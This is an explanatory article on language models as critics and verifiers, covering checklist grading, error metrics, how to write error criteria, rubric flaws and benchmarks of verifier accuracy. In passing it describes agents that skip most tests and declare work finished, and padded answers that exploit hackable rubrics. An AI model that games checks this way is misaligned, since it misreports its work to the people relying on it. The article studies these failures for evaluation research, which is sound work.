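# Language models as critics and verifiers: checklists of error types and the limits of model-based grading

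## What a model critic does and how its mistakes are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code and mathematical proofs, in response to instructions. Some of what it writes is wrong, and the errors usually read as smoothly as the rest. A common remedy is to have a second language model check the output. A second model that returns a verdict of correct or flawed is a verifier, which papers also call a judge, grader or autograder. One that describes the errors it finds in words is a critic, whether or not it also gives a verdict. A well-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained to point out bugs in code. The checking model's instructions can be a single question ("is this correct?"), which produces a free-form verdict, or they can include a rubric, meaning any written grading standard. A checklist is a rubric made of separate criteria,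 each of which the model answers with yes, no or not applicable.

People could do this checking, and for important work they often still do, but there is too much to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that human review comments per line fell as output grew. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company that had ordered a doubling of output. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled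 and automated review took over part of the work.

Careful reading is also slow. Raters for *Exposía* (2026), a collection of student research proposals and peer feedback, typically needed one to two hours to grade one proposal criterion by criterion. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives similar grounds for automating proof checking, since human verification is expensive and slow.

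Adding a second model as a reviewer does not necessarily reduce people's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, found no sign that AI review eliminates overload. The interviews suggest instead that overload leads people to use AI review.

The second model can be the same model in a fresh session. In a small single-author experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different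 one.

### History

Checklist grading grew out of the practice of critiquing answers against written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of roughly ten, then rewrite the answer, so that AI could take over part of the supervision of AI. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the list was the same for every input. Yes/no checklists arrived in 2024. TICK used a model to derive a separate checklist from each user instruction, while *CheckEval* (2024) broke general quality criteria into yes/no questions. Lee et al. (2025) found that those questions raised the average agreement between 12 evaluator models by 0.45. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues,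 or nearly ten per dialogue, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026).

### One run, step by step

In each run, the critic reads the source, the output and the checklist. In an invented example, the source is a short note from a city transport office. The office reports that average weekday bus ridership rose from 40,000 in 2024 to 46,000 in 2025. Fares fell in March 2025 and a new line opened the same month, so the office cannot separate the two effects. The output is a model's summary of the note: ridership rose 15% to 46,000 after a fare cut in March 2025, the new line makes the cause uncertain, and 72% of riders call the service reliable. The model made up the 72% figure, as the note contains no survey of riders.

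The verifier now reads all three texts and answers the criteria, with a piece of evidence for each answer.

| Criterion | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure in the summary appears in the source or follows from it by arithmetic | No | "72% of riders": no matching passage in the source |
| The summary states the main result | Yes | "46,000 in 2025" |
| The summary asserts no cause that the source leaves open | Yes | "cannot separate the two effects" |
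| Every date matches the source | Yes | "March 2025" |
| If the summary quotes a person, the words match the source | Not applicable | The summary contains no quotation |

A developer can put all five criteria into one call to the model or make a separate call for each. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that collects published checklist methods, supports both.

A person or an ordinary program can check the evidence column. *VERDI* (2026) describes a program that extracts the quoted passages from the verifier's analysis and searches for each in the source, requiring 80% overlap in wording for a match. An invented figure is hard to check this way because there is no source passage to quote, so *VERDI* gives claims labels such as verified, fabricated or not found. The prompt in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) is stricter about proof. It requires a concrete counterexample for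 a violation and an answer of "unknown" when evidence is missing, and the software also changes any yes or no without valid evidence to "unknown". Under those rules, the 72% could easily be marked "unknown" unless the criterion stated that a figure's absence from the source is itself the counterexample.

A model verifier can quote evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared two model verifiers with conventional code on 744 checks of voice-agent calls in September 2026. Each verifier agreed with the code on about 99% of the checks, many of which were simple, such as whether the agent had used a required tool. The code served as a point of comparison and was not assumed to be always right. The few errors included a verdict that contradicted the evidence the verifier had quoted.

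A pass rule then turns the five answers into one verdict. If the rule is "all applicable criteria must pass", the bus summary fails because of its invented figure. A rule based on the share of yes answers can give a different result. Zhou and Tan define a pass rate as the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions, which here is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Excluding the criterion that does not apply raises the rate to 3 out of 4, or 75%, so a summary containing a fabricated statistic would pass a 70% threshold. Weighting the criteria also changes the score. If the figures criterion has a weight of 100 and the other three applicable criteria have 20 each, the summary scores 60 out of 160, or 38%.

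Code can apply the rule without a language model. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses models to propose checks and audit the evidence, but fixed code computes every verdict. A check that could not run is recorded as "not verified" and does not count in the output's favour.

### Counting the mistakes

To count a verifier's mistakes, researchers need outputs already known to be correct or flawed. This known status is called the gold label, and it usually comes from human experts. Suppose experts have labelled 20 summaries as flawed and 80 as correct, and the verifier catches 16 of the flawed ones but wrongly flags 8 of the correct ones.

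| | Verifier flags it | Verifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed summary | 16 (caught) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Correct summary | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (rightly passed) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A miss is an error that the verifier fails to flag. A false alarm is a correct output, or a correct part of one, that it flags as wrong. The usual measures all come from four counts: misses, false alarms, errors flagged, and correct work accepted.

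| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of flawed outputs that the verifier catches | 16/20 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of correct outputs that it passes | 72/80 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that point to a flawed output | 16/24 = 67% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 88/100 = 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (80% + 90%)/2 = 85% |

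The miss rate is whatever sensitivity leaves over, 20% here, and the false-alarm rate is what specificity leaves over, 10%.

An accuracy of 88% is only slightly better than that of a verifier that passes everything, which would be right about all 80 correct summaries and score 80% without catching a single flawed one. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. Precision falls when flawed outputs are rarer, even if the verifier has not changed. The F1 score, which many papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It is 73% here and does not count the 72 correct summaries that the verifier passed.

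Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, have a further argument for the measure in their title, and it starts from what people often do with verifiers, which is to compare how frequently different models go wrong. Let x be the true share of flawed outputs. The share that the verifier flags is then

flagged share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

With the numbers above, a model whose outputs are flawed 20% of the time appears to fail 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and one whose outputs are flawed 30% of the time appears to fail 31% of the time. The true gap of ten points shrinks to seven because it is multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (here 0.7). Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy also preserves the most of any real difference between models. In 100,000 simulated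 contests among three verifiers, Collot and colleagues found that choosing by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

This is a good argument for comparing models, but it is much less relevant to using a verifier as a gate on single outputs, as one of Collot and colleagues' own examples shows. On 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule, one verifier caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. Another caught 47 and raised 69. Balanced accuracy favours the first (81% against 75%), while plain accuracy favours the second (90% against 85%). Collot and colleagues call the first verifier the correct choice. It catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed violation does serious harm, but not if every false alarm takes up an hour of an expert's time.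 An average of the two error rates can't settle the choice without information about the consequences of each kind of error.

A verifier can also reject a faulty output for the wrong reason. If it had failed the bus summary because it wrongly disputed the 15%, and had overlooked the invented 72%, the table would still record a success. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 888 expert-annotated mathematical proofs. It scored each model once on its verdict alone and once on whether its reasons and the location of the error also agreed with the experts'. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs by the first count and 55.1% by the second. The average drop across the eleven model configurations was 12.3 points. The second count is the relevant one for a critic, because its written comments are the product.

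### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Papers on verifiers use "false positive" in contradictory ways. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use it for an incorrect response that earns a reward. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses it for accepting an incorrect or empty answer, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) for accepting an incomplete proof. By these definitions, the 4 misses in the table above are the false positives. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, and Naik and colleagues use the term for a sound proof that the verifier rejects, which would make the 8 false alarms the false positives.

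Both usages are valid, depending on whether "positive" means "this is correct" or "this has an error", as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. The choice changes what the true positive rate and precision measure. Kong and colleagues compute their true positive rate on valid proofs, so it corresponds to specificity in the table above, not to the share of errors caught. If correct outputs are the positive class, precision becomes the share of passed summaries that are correct (72 out of 76), and the same verifier's precision rises from 67% to 95%. Balanced accuracy stays at 85% either way.

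From here on, "false alarm" means flagging something correct, "miss" means letting an error through, and "sensitivity" means the share of flawed outputs caught, even where the original paper used different terms.

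## Writing an error definition with a trigger condition

A common first draft of a criterion for summaries is "no unsupported claims". It should catch the bus summary's invented claim that 72% of riders call the service reliable. But a verifier could just as well use it to flag the 15% rise in ridership, because the transport office's note gives only the two totals. Whoever writes the criterion has to settle such cases in advance.

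### The parts of a criterion

The table builds a usable version one part at a time, with a case that each part decides.

| Part | Wording | Case that it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unsupported claim | An invented survey result and an invented date go under one heading in the error counts |
| Definition | The note does not contain the claim, even in other words | "72% of riders call the service reliable" is a violation |
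| Trigger condition | Applies to every statement of fact that the summary presents as coming from the note. If there is none, answer "not applicable" | "According to the census, the city has 300,000 inhabitants" names another source, so the criterion does not apply to it |
| Exemptions | Rounding, and arithmetic on figures in the note | "Ridership rose 15%" passes, because 46,000 is 1.15 times 40,000 |
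| Evidence | Quote the claim and the closest passage in the note, or write "no related passage" | A complaint that reads only "the summary exaggerates" does not count |
| Severity | Major if the claim contains a figure, a date or a cause, otherwise minor | "The popular new line" is a minor violation, since the note has nothing on popularity |
| Consequence | A major violation fails the summary and a minor one becomes a comment. Do not flag claims that merely build on one already flagged | "So most riders are satisfied", straight after the 72%, is not a second violation |

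Trigger conditions and exemptions both keep a statement from failing the criterion, but they should affect the score differently. The 15% passes because the criterion applied and the summary met it. A summary containing only census figures would get "not applicable", which should count neither for nor against it.

The definition also has to distinguish the error from similar ones. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a study of how to trace failures in teams of AI agents, reports much better results with three broad error categories than with detailed ones. Much of the error with the detailed categories came from confusing closely related subtypes. A useful test for whether to separate two errors comes from a prompt in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which counts two incidents as the same failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect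 or prevent both. By that test, an invented survey and an invented date belong together, since searching the note for the claim exposes both. An omitted main result needs its own criterion because it leaves no claim to search for.

The same prompt tells the model not to report a failure mode unless it can quote evidence of it. That works for errors the output contains. For an omission, the criterion should instead ask for a quotation from the source passage that the summary should have covered. *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives each broad error category a diagnostic question and typical evidence. For perception errors, the question is whether the agent misunderstood what was visible. Human annotators then look for the earliest step that introduced a new error and leave out steps that only inherited one. This is much like the rule in the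 last row of the table.

### When a criterion does not apply

Trigger conditions matter most when people reuse a list in a new setting. MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) lists 14 ways that teams of language-model agents fail. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of these can occur only if the agents communicate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted the list to agents working alone and had to remove "disobey role specification" and reinterpret communication breakdowns as failures to carry information from one step to the next. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), even in teams, conversation resets and repeated steps do not arise when each agent keeps its own context, because they presuppose a shared process.

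Adding a trigger condition to an error definition, such as "applies if at least two agents exchange messages", would prevent many misapplications without a new edition of the error catalogue. Without the condition, a verifier that must answer yes or no has to either report an error that did not occur or give credit for avoiding one that could not have occurred. Even with a written condition, verifiers sometimes apply the criterion when the condition is not met.

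"Not applicable" is also different from "cannot tell". If the bus summary quotes nobody, the criterion on quotations does not apply. If it quotes the office's director from an attachment that the verifier never received, the criterion applies but the evidence is missing. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, has a separate "cannot assess" verdict for missing information, with four ways to score it: skip, zero, partial or fail. Skipping a criterion raises the pass rate, as it did for the bus summary. This is right when the criterion does not apply but generous when evidence is missing, because a model could then raise its score by leaving out whatever a checker would need.

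### Critical errors and justification gaps

A scheme with only two error types can be detailed enough if each type comes with instructions on what to do next. Huang and Yang (2025) built one for International Mathematical Olympiad problems in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. In their system, a model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model then checks the proof as a verifier, writes a "bug report" and revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, the system solved five of the six problems from 2025.

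The prompt limits the verifier to finding and reporting issues, which the verifier must not repair. A proof counts as correct only if every step is rigorously justified. The verifier sorts each issue into one of two classes.

| | Critical error | Justification gap |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any error that "breaks the logical chain of the proof", whether a logical fallacy or a factual error | The conclusion may be correct, but the argument for it is incomplete, hand-wavy or not rigorous enough |
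| Example | Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D; calculating 2 + 3 = 6 | Swapping a limit and an integral without showing that this is allowed |
| Procedure | Explain the error and state that it invalidates this line of reasoning. Do not check steps that rely on it, but do check independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases | Explain the gap, state that the conclusion will be assumed true, and check all later steps on that assumption |

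(The inequality fails, for example, with A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0, which would make 2 greater than 4.)

For each issue, the verifier must quote the phrase or equation where it occurs and name its class. It also writes a log that goes through the proof step by step.

Under these procedures, if a proof rests on a false inequality in its second line, the verifier reports that error but not its consequences. If the second line is only under-explained and the seventh contains an arithmetic mistake, the verifier still reaches the mistake, which it might miss if it stopped at the first problem.

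Huang and Yang distinguish major gaps, which can invalidate a whole proof, from minor ones, which they concede "may not even be well defined" because a minor gap can simply be a concise argument. Their system rejects a proof if critical errors or major gaps persist, but the prompt does not define "major".

The authors report that the verifier also errs roughly there, based on long use rather than measured error rates. They write that it seldom misses critical errors, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Issues it labels critical are not always critical, but they almost always need some revision. It can also flag steps as gaps when they are only slightly beyond trivial and mathematicians would not consider them gaps. An optional second reading of the bug report removes mistaken complaints. If the solver disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to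 reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five separate verifier runs.

These are two people's impressions of their own system, and the five solved problems are a result for the whole loop, so they don't measure how much the two definitions contributed. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that the prompt matters. It tested the open model Qwen3-30B with three different prompts on the same proofs. One came from the "Gemini Agent", the testing group MathArena's name for Huang and Yang's system. With that prompt, 57.6% of the proofs that the model accepted were correct, compared with 18.3% under a general-purpose prompt. But the model also accepted fewer of the correct proofs, 87.1% instead of 99.9%.

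### A machine-readable definition

Developers can also store a criterion as a structured record for software to read. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, encoded 13 of MAST's categories in JSON, a common text format for data. Category 3.2, "weak verification", would cover an agent that runs one of a program's twelve tests and declares the program finished. Its entry has these fields:

| Field | Content | Role |
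|---|---|---|
| `category` | 3.2 | Identifier |
| `mast_definition` | "Performs only superficial or incomplete verification" | Definition |
| `slot_schema` | Two blanks for a model to fill: the check that the agent skipped or did superficially, and what a thorough check would include | Evidence |
| `repair_instruction` | Rewrite the step so that it checks the result thoroughly against the task's requirements | Consequence |
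| `forbidden_actions` | No made-up results, no checks unrelated to the task | Limits on the repair |
| `postcheck` | The new step verifies thoroughly, and its text differs from the old one | Test of the repair |

The entry has no trigger condition and no severity. Hou and colleagues did not need them, because they use the entries to repair errors that annotators have already found and then check whether later errors disappear too. Using this entry to find errors in new runs would require a trigger condition, perhaps "applies if the agent reports a result that it had the means to check". The entry would then not apply to an agent that skipped eleven of the twelve tests because it had no way to run them.

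The boundary between categories 3.2 and 3.3 shows how easily a definition can shift. In *EDGE*, 3.3 covers an agent that skips verification entirely or verifies against the wrong criteria. But MAST's own names, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists them, are "no or incomplete verification" for 3.2 and "incorrect verification" for 3.3. An agent that checks nothing therefore belongs in 3.3 under *EDGE*'s definition and in 3.2 under MAST's names, so error counts from the two would differ even if the agents behaved identically.

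### How a criterion goes wrong

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the data company Snorkel AI, sorts the flaws of rubrics into eight categories. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from the early critiques, and the experts revised them over four rounds until they found no new flaws. Most of the examples below come from this paper.

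| Flaw | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | One ten-point item: the summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | Score each property separately |
| Subjective | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | Write down what counts, for instance that it defines the term and gives one example |
| No fixed reference | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices | Supply the correct totals and the permitted rounding |
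| Undecidable from the evidence | All the recommended restaurants are open right now | Name the source to consult, how many restaurants to check, and what to do if sources conflict |
| Wrong or needlessly strict demand | Five academic citations in a haiku | Delete it, unless the user asked for it |

Qi and colleagues treat a missing reference and an undecidable question as one flaw, "ungrounded", but the two problems need different fixes. An answer key permanently solves the problem for the invoices, but it can't establish which restaurants are open tonight. A verifier without web access can only answer "cannot assess" to that question.

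Subjective wording led to more disagreement between graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests from early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports by three AI research tools against the same yes/no criteria. The two models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or about depth.

Splitting a compound criterion can also go too far. A rubric with separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" penalizes one fault three times. Qi and colleagues suggest removing a criterion and asking whether anything would go unmeasured. By that test, "the output is valid JSON" and "the output has the required keys" should both stay, even though the second depends on the first, because valid JSON can still have the wrong keys.

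The remaining categories concern the list as a whole. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks, makes this distinction explicit. A list may omit a requirement, or it may give nearly the same score to good and bad answers. It may also be "hackable". For example, a list might award full marks for at least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not. Graders would agree perfectly on the count, but a padded answer would still get full marks. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, found that high agreement between raters does not make a rubric hard to exploit.

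Even trained people don't always agree on these flaws. Pairs of experts gave the same label 87% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The flaws seem to matter, but only modestly by this evidence. Rubrics averaged 3.66 flaws where a model's preferences under them differed from people's, and 3.15 where they matched.

Software can find some of the flaws. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and compared its labels with the experts' on 50 rubrics. Its best F1 score was 0.86, for subjective wording. It scored 0.64 for compound criteria, 0.44 for ungrounded ones and zero for hackable rubrics, of which there were few. A cruder signal, how much a rubric's total score varied across four answers to the same task, did better on ungrounded criteria, scoring 0.72.

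The F1 of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks because subjective wording was so common, affecting 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the model-written ones. If 70% of rubrics have a flaw, a program that flags every rubric has a precision of 70% and a sensitivity of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Qi and colleagues also chose each cut-off to maximise F1 on the test rubrics, which favours the method.

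A later version of *RIFT* tested detection by introducing one flaw at a time into good rubrics. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the flaw correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for a strong language model that answered directly. Merging several criteria into a compound one is a flaw, but it raised one of the measurements, the average relevance per criterion, because the merged criterion touched on more of the task. A system that generates rubrics to maximise that average would therefore tend to produce compound criteria.

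### Criteria as program code

Code can check a criterion if a fixed rule determines the answer from the text and a reference that the program has. For the *EDGE* entry on weak verification, code can confirm that the new step differs from the old one, but a model or a person has to judge whether the verification is now thorough. For the bus checklist, a program can look up every date and figure in the note, recompute the 15% and compare quotations letter by letter, but it can't reliably tell whether "after a fare cut" implies that the fare cut caused the rise.

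Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automated the writing of such code. The method starts from model outputs already labelled as correct or incorrect. A language model drafts several small sets of Python functions, each of which returns true or false for one property of an output. The software runs every set on the labelled outputs and picks one to improve, using the score

F1 + α × √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × (number of functions) + γ × (1 if the set gets more than half of each class right, otherwise 0).

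T is the number of selections so far, and t is the number of times the software has picked this set, so the square root favours sets picked less often. The weights α, β and γ are adjustable. The model then receives up to ten wrongly accepted and ten wrongly rejected outputs, identifies the loopholes and excessive restrictions, and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the software returns the set with the best F1. The final sets had between one and six functions.

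The functions must not use the network, read files or contain memorised labels. A language model still prepares their input by extracting fields such as "final answer" from the output. If it extracts the wrong answer, even correct code will check the wrong answer.

These are the F1 scores, in percent, for the functions that GPT-5.4 wrote:

| Task | First draft | After the search | After the search, on another model's outputs |
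|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Calling software functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The search clearly helps, but some first drafts were close to useless. GPT-4.1, whose outputs were the development data, solved 36.7% of the AIME problems. A program that rejects every output would therefore score 38.8 on an F1 averaged over correct and incorrect outputs, exactly the first draft's score in the table. The last column is the fairer test because the middle one uses the same outputs as the search. Scores also depend on which model writes the code. On instruction following, Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions reached 81.5, and 79.5 on the other model's outputs.

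The functions can score high without defining errors well. The best set for AIME compares the final answer with a reference answer, which nobody has for a new problem. It also rejects any solution that contains the word "try" twelve or more times. The best set for programming includes a check for words such as "probably" and "maybe". Hesitant wording may well go along with wrong answers, but it isn't an error, and a correct program with a doubtful comment would fail that check.

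One of the early programming sets includes a function with a trigger condition. The function rejects slow brute-force solutions only if the problem involves large inputs, such as a number of 100,000 or more. For smaller problems it returns "true", because the required format has no value for "not applicable". This doesn't affect the result if a solution must pass every check, but if the score is the share of checks passed, each check that doesn't apply counts as a pass.

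## Applying one criterion to one output

A good criterion is useful only if the verifier correctly judges whether the output meets it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do so. Its test, RuVerBench, consists of 2,458 pairs of one output and one yes/no criterion, each with a human label. In 1,615 pairs, the output is an AI-written research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843, it is a trajectory, the complete log of a coding agent's messages, tool calls and results. Trajectories average about 49,400 tokens and can run to 180 turns.

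The criteria come from four existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Peng and colleagues still audited a sample of 300 and removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or source to compare against. They also dropped criteria that depended on taste or combined several independent conditions. The scores therefore measure how well verifiers do with good criteria, and would presumably be lower with an unedited list.

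Hired annotators and an internal team labelled every pair separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of pairs, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for some of the 18 models that Peng and colleagues ran in spring 2026.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
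| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models look about as good as people, but each human score is the average of the two groups, which were far apart on trajectories. The hired annotators scored 94.8 there and the internal team 86.2. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal team but more than five points worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also favors people because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the gold label, so an error that both made counts as correct for them and against any model that avoided it.

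The categories show where the strongest models differ.

| Category | What the criteria concern | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | Structure and presentation | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Reports: numbers | Counts, dates, time windows | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Reports: logic | Reasoning, causes, implicit conditions | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Reports: facts | Claims and evidence | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
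| Coding: task | Requested behaviour and code changes | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Coding: planning | Progress through several steps | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |
| Coding: tools | Tool calls and use of their results | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| Coding: rules | Safety, system and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Across all 18 models, logic and facts were harder than format and numbers, and the lowest coding scores were on tools and rules. The top models don't follow this pattern closely. Gemini, for instance, got its best coding score on tools. Weaker models often do very poorly in one category. For example, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3 on planning but 64.7 on tools.

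Small differences between coding categories mean little. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria are unmet, or about 36 per category, and they determine half of each category's balanced accuracy. On average, each additional wrong verdict on an unmet criterion lowers a category's score by 1.4 points.

### Partial satisfaction and requirement expansion

Peng and colleagues compared wrong verdicts from the strongest models with the human annotators' reasons and found two main kinds of failure.

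In partial satisfaction, the verifier accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, which produces a miss. One criterion required a table row on a particular study to include the study's title, the F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that lacked these fields because the row gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion. A coding criterion required the agent to merge similar software tests into parameterized ones, which run a single test on many inputs. GPT-5.4 noticed that the agent had merged some tests but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained.

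Requirement expansion is the opposite error, in which the verifier adds a requirement that is not in the criterion and produces a false alarm. For example, one report correctly described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

These extra demands often come from requirements whose condition was not met. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps, or steps whose condition had not arisen, as compulsory. A grader making the same mistake on the bus summary would fail it on "if the summary quotes a person, the words match the source" because the summary quotes nobody. The answer format may be part of the cause, since the coding prompt allows only "success" and "fail" and has no "not applicable".

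Some errors are harder to assign to either type. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English. Another required the agent to read a file before editing it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed an agent that hadn't read the file, on the grounds that the agent had just created it and already had its contents. In both cases the grading model applied a rule that seemed more sensible than the written one. Adding "including files that the agent has just created" to the second criterion would rule out Gemini's exception.

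A model can be strict on one kind of output and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on trajectories but often accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on trajectories but strict about facts and formatting in reports. A developer who wants a strict verifier therefore has to test each candidate on the kind of output it will check. The top three models also had few errors in common.

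### Strict and lenient wording

The obvious remedy for a verifier that is too lenient is to tell it to be strict. Peng and colleagues tested a strict and a flexible addition to the prompt with six models on a fixed fifth of the benchmark. The strict addition told the model to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely, while the flexible one told it to accept paraphrases and equivalent solutions. The table shows the change in points compared with the standard prompt.

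| Verifier | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. On trajectories, the two weakest models did gain most from strict wording, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. These results fit at least as well with the explanation that strict wording helps a verifier that passes too many outputs and harms one that is already demanding.

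The coding part of this subset also has few unmet criteria, about 29 if their share is the same as in the full benchmark. Changing one of those verdicts could then shift the overall score by about 1.7 points. The gains of 8.5 and 11.8 points are probably real, but most of the smaller changes could each come from two or three verdicts.

### Several criteria in one call

Putting several criteria into one call saves money, because the model reads the output only once. With research reports, grading two to four criteria per call changed accuracy modestly, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

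With coding trajectories, it was severe:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding set, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than a coin toss. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to evidence being scattered over a trajectory, because the model has to find different tool calls, edits and repairs in the same long log for each criterion. A majority vote over repeated runs added at most 4.5 points on trajectories, too little to offset losses of this size.

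Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, also found that judging one criterion per call works better, this time with shorter texts. In their benchmark, a model judges whether a chatbot's response meets one requirement of the user's instruction. GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% judging one criterion per call and 70.4% judging the whole checklist at once. For Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Asking for reasons before the verdict also helped; without them, GPT-4.1's single-criterion score fell to 75.5%.

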